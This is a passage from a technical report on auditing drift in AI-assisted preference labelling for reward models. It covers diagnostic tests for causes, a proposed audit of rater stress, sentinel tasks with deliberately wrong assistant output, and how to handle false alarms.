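The developer can replace a fifth of the fixed set each period to keep it reasonably current, and the remaining four fifths link one period to the next. Labelling 1,000 fixed and 1,000 fresh pairs both with and without AI assistance takes 4,000 labels. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label reported for Skywork-Reward-V2, this would cost $400 to $2,800 per period.

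### Finding the cause

A team that logs every change to its labelling process can compare the date the drift began with the dates of those changes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for sudden changes in labels around new guidelines, model versions and vendor policies. A matching date suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, so each likely cause needs its own test.

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for | Test |
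|---|---|---|
| New assistant version | Only assisted labels change on fixed pairs | Randomly show raters the old or new output for the same pairs |
| Different prompts | The gap within each topic stays the same | Recalculate the gap using the earlier mix of topics |
| Changed instructions | Both groups' labels may change, by different amounts | Randomly give raters the old or new instructions |
| Practised raters | The gap changes gradually and differs between veterans and newcomers | Compare new recruits with veterans in the same week |
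| Changed unassisted group | Only unassisted labels change on fixed pairs | Have a new supervised group relabel some of the pairs |

A change in topics can widen the overall gap between assisted and unassisted labels even when raters treat each kind of pair exactly as before. Suppose the gap is 10 points on code and 2 points on chat, and the share of code rises from 25% to 60%. The overall gap then grows from 4.0 to 6.8 points. Reweighting the new sample to 25% code brings it back to 4.0. If reweighting left a difference, the developer would check whether the responses had changed in other ways, such as becoming longer.

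To test whether a new assistant version caused the drift, the developer can collect labels from current raters using both the new output and the exact output that earlier raters saw, if the assistance record kept it. If only the labels made with the new output differ from the earlier labels, the new version is the likely cause. If both sets differ, the raters or their instructions have probably changed.

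Practice can affect unassisted raters as well as assisted ones, as Jain and colleagues' later round suggested. Comparing newcomers with veterans is only suggestive, because people who stay in a project may have been better from the start. Following the same raters over several months would help separate the effects of practice from those of turnover.

No analysis can separate the effects of two changes that reach all raters on the same day. If a new version of the assistant and new instructions are both due, the developer should release them several weeks apart or randomly assign raters to the four combinations of old and new. Random assignment is better because it also shows whether the new instructions affect how people use the new assistant.

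### The 2026 audit framework for rater state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose the closest published equivalent to such an audit, but it concerns raters' stress and has no results yet. They suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses offering immediate and unconditional emotional validation. A chatbot trained on these raters' labels might then offer such validation to people in distress, but not to people asking factual questions.

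The paper's audit examines chatbots' responses and does not need the raters' labels. It collects at least five responses from every model to each of 200 prompts, with 50 prompts each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety cases. Software measures features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how often it does so compared with suggesting practical help. The paper sets thresholds for success in advance, which makes the plan easier to test.

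The planned pilot would compare three stages in the training of one openly available model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o, an AI model, rated the newly generated preference comparisons used to train Tulu, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about stressed human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the pilot as a test of the measurement method and say it cannot identify rater state as the cause. Testing the most direct of their five predictions, that preferences shift as raters see more distressing content, requires companies' private data on individual raters.

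The framework therefore provides no evidence about the size of rater-state bias or of drift in assisted labels, but its advice on controls is still useful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would count it against their hypothesis if apparent drift disappeared after controlling for topic, model version and guidelines, and the same standard suits an audit of AI assistance. A developer running such an audit can also assign AI help at random, which would be unethical with sustained distress.

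### When unassisted raters are poor judges

Unassisted raters may be too inaccurate on hard tasks to serve as a reference. Suppose assisted raters' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. If unassisted raters are right 75% of the time and the two groups' errors are independent, agreement between the groups falls from 65% to 60%, which a large audit could detect. If unassisted raters are right only 55% of the time, agreement falls from 53% to 52%. If they guess, agreement stays at 50% however inaccurate the assisted labels become.

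The directional gap may still change, for instance if assisted raters begin choosing longer answers, but the developer could not tell from the audit whether the new choices were better. On hard tasks, the audit set therefore also needs pairs with expert labels or checkable answers, such as code that can be run or mathematics problems with known solutions. The developer can then measure whether each group is becoming more or less accurate.

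Ordinary pairs may contain too few of the assistant's mistakes to measure over-reliance. If the assistant is wrong on 2% of pairs, an audit of 1,000 will include about 20 wrong suggestions. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, propose adding sentinel tasks, which have known answers and deliberately wrong AI output. With 200 of these, the estimate of how often raters resist a wrong suggestion would have a standard error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. Unassisted raters should judge the same pairs, since some would be difficult even without the bad advice.

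Yin and colleagues designed sentinels because a bonus for accuracy gives raters little reason to check an accurate assistant. A rater who copies an assistant that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time. They prove that under simple accuracy-based pay, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the assistant's error rate. Reducing errors from 10% to 1% therefore makes this minimum ten times larger. A bonus for correct answers on sentinels avoids the problem because the developer controls how common sentinels are. The proof assumes that raters weigh effort against pay rationally.

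Sentinels work only if raters cannot recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest making them by editing the assistant's output or reusing mistakes that people have corrected. Reused mistakes are more realistic, but a developer may not have many. Adding sentinels can also change the rater behaviour they are meant to measure. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the assistant is wrong on 2% of the others, raters see wrong output about 7% of the time and may become more careful than usual.

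Checkable pairs cannot replace the rest of the audit, because an assistant could improve raters' judgement of code while shifting their preferences in poetry towards its own. Comparing assisted labels with unassisted ones can still measure that shift, but it cannot establish which preferences are better.

### What to do after an alarm

Many alarms will be false. Suppose drift occurs in one month out of 20, and the monthly test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 100 months, the developer can expect about 4 true alarms and 4.75 false ones. Replacing the assisted labels after every alarm would discard good data more than half the time.

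NAEP is an example of a project that tolerates frequent false alarms. According to NCES's *t statistics*, NAEP stops scoring a question when the difference between old and new scores, divided by its standard error, is above 1.5 or below −1.5. NCES estimates that about 15% of acceptable differences fail this test when the sample is large. After a failure, the trainer and supervisor investigate, and they usually discuss more answers with the scorers or retrain them before scoring resumes.

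A reward-model team could keep new assisted labels out of training for a few days while it investigates. It would first check the assistance record for errors and repeat the comparison on new pairs. Reading some of the disagreements would also help, because the gap can grow when assisted labels improve, for example when the assistant begins catching false citations. The team can confirm such an improvement on factual questions by using pairs with checkable answers. For questions of taste, what to do about the gap depends on whether the developer wants assisted or unassisted judgement.

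If the assistant has made the labels worse, the developer can restore the assistant's previous version and relabel the affected pairs. If the labels have changed for an acceptable reason but the target is still unassisted judgement, the developer needs a new correction, which requires new calibration labels. Using the audit labels instead would make them part of the calibration, so the developer would have to collect another audit set to check the result.
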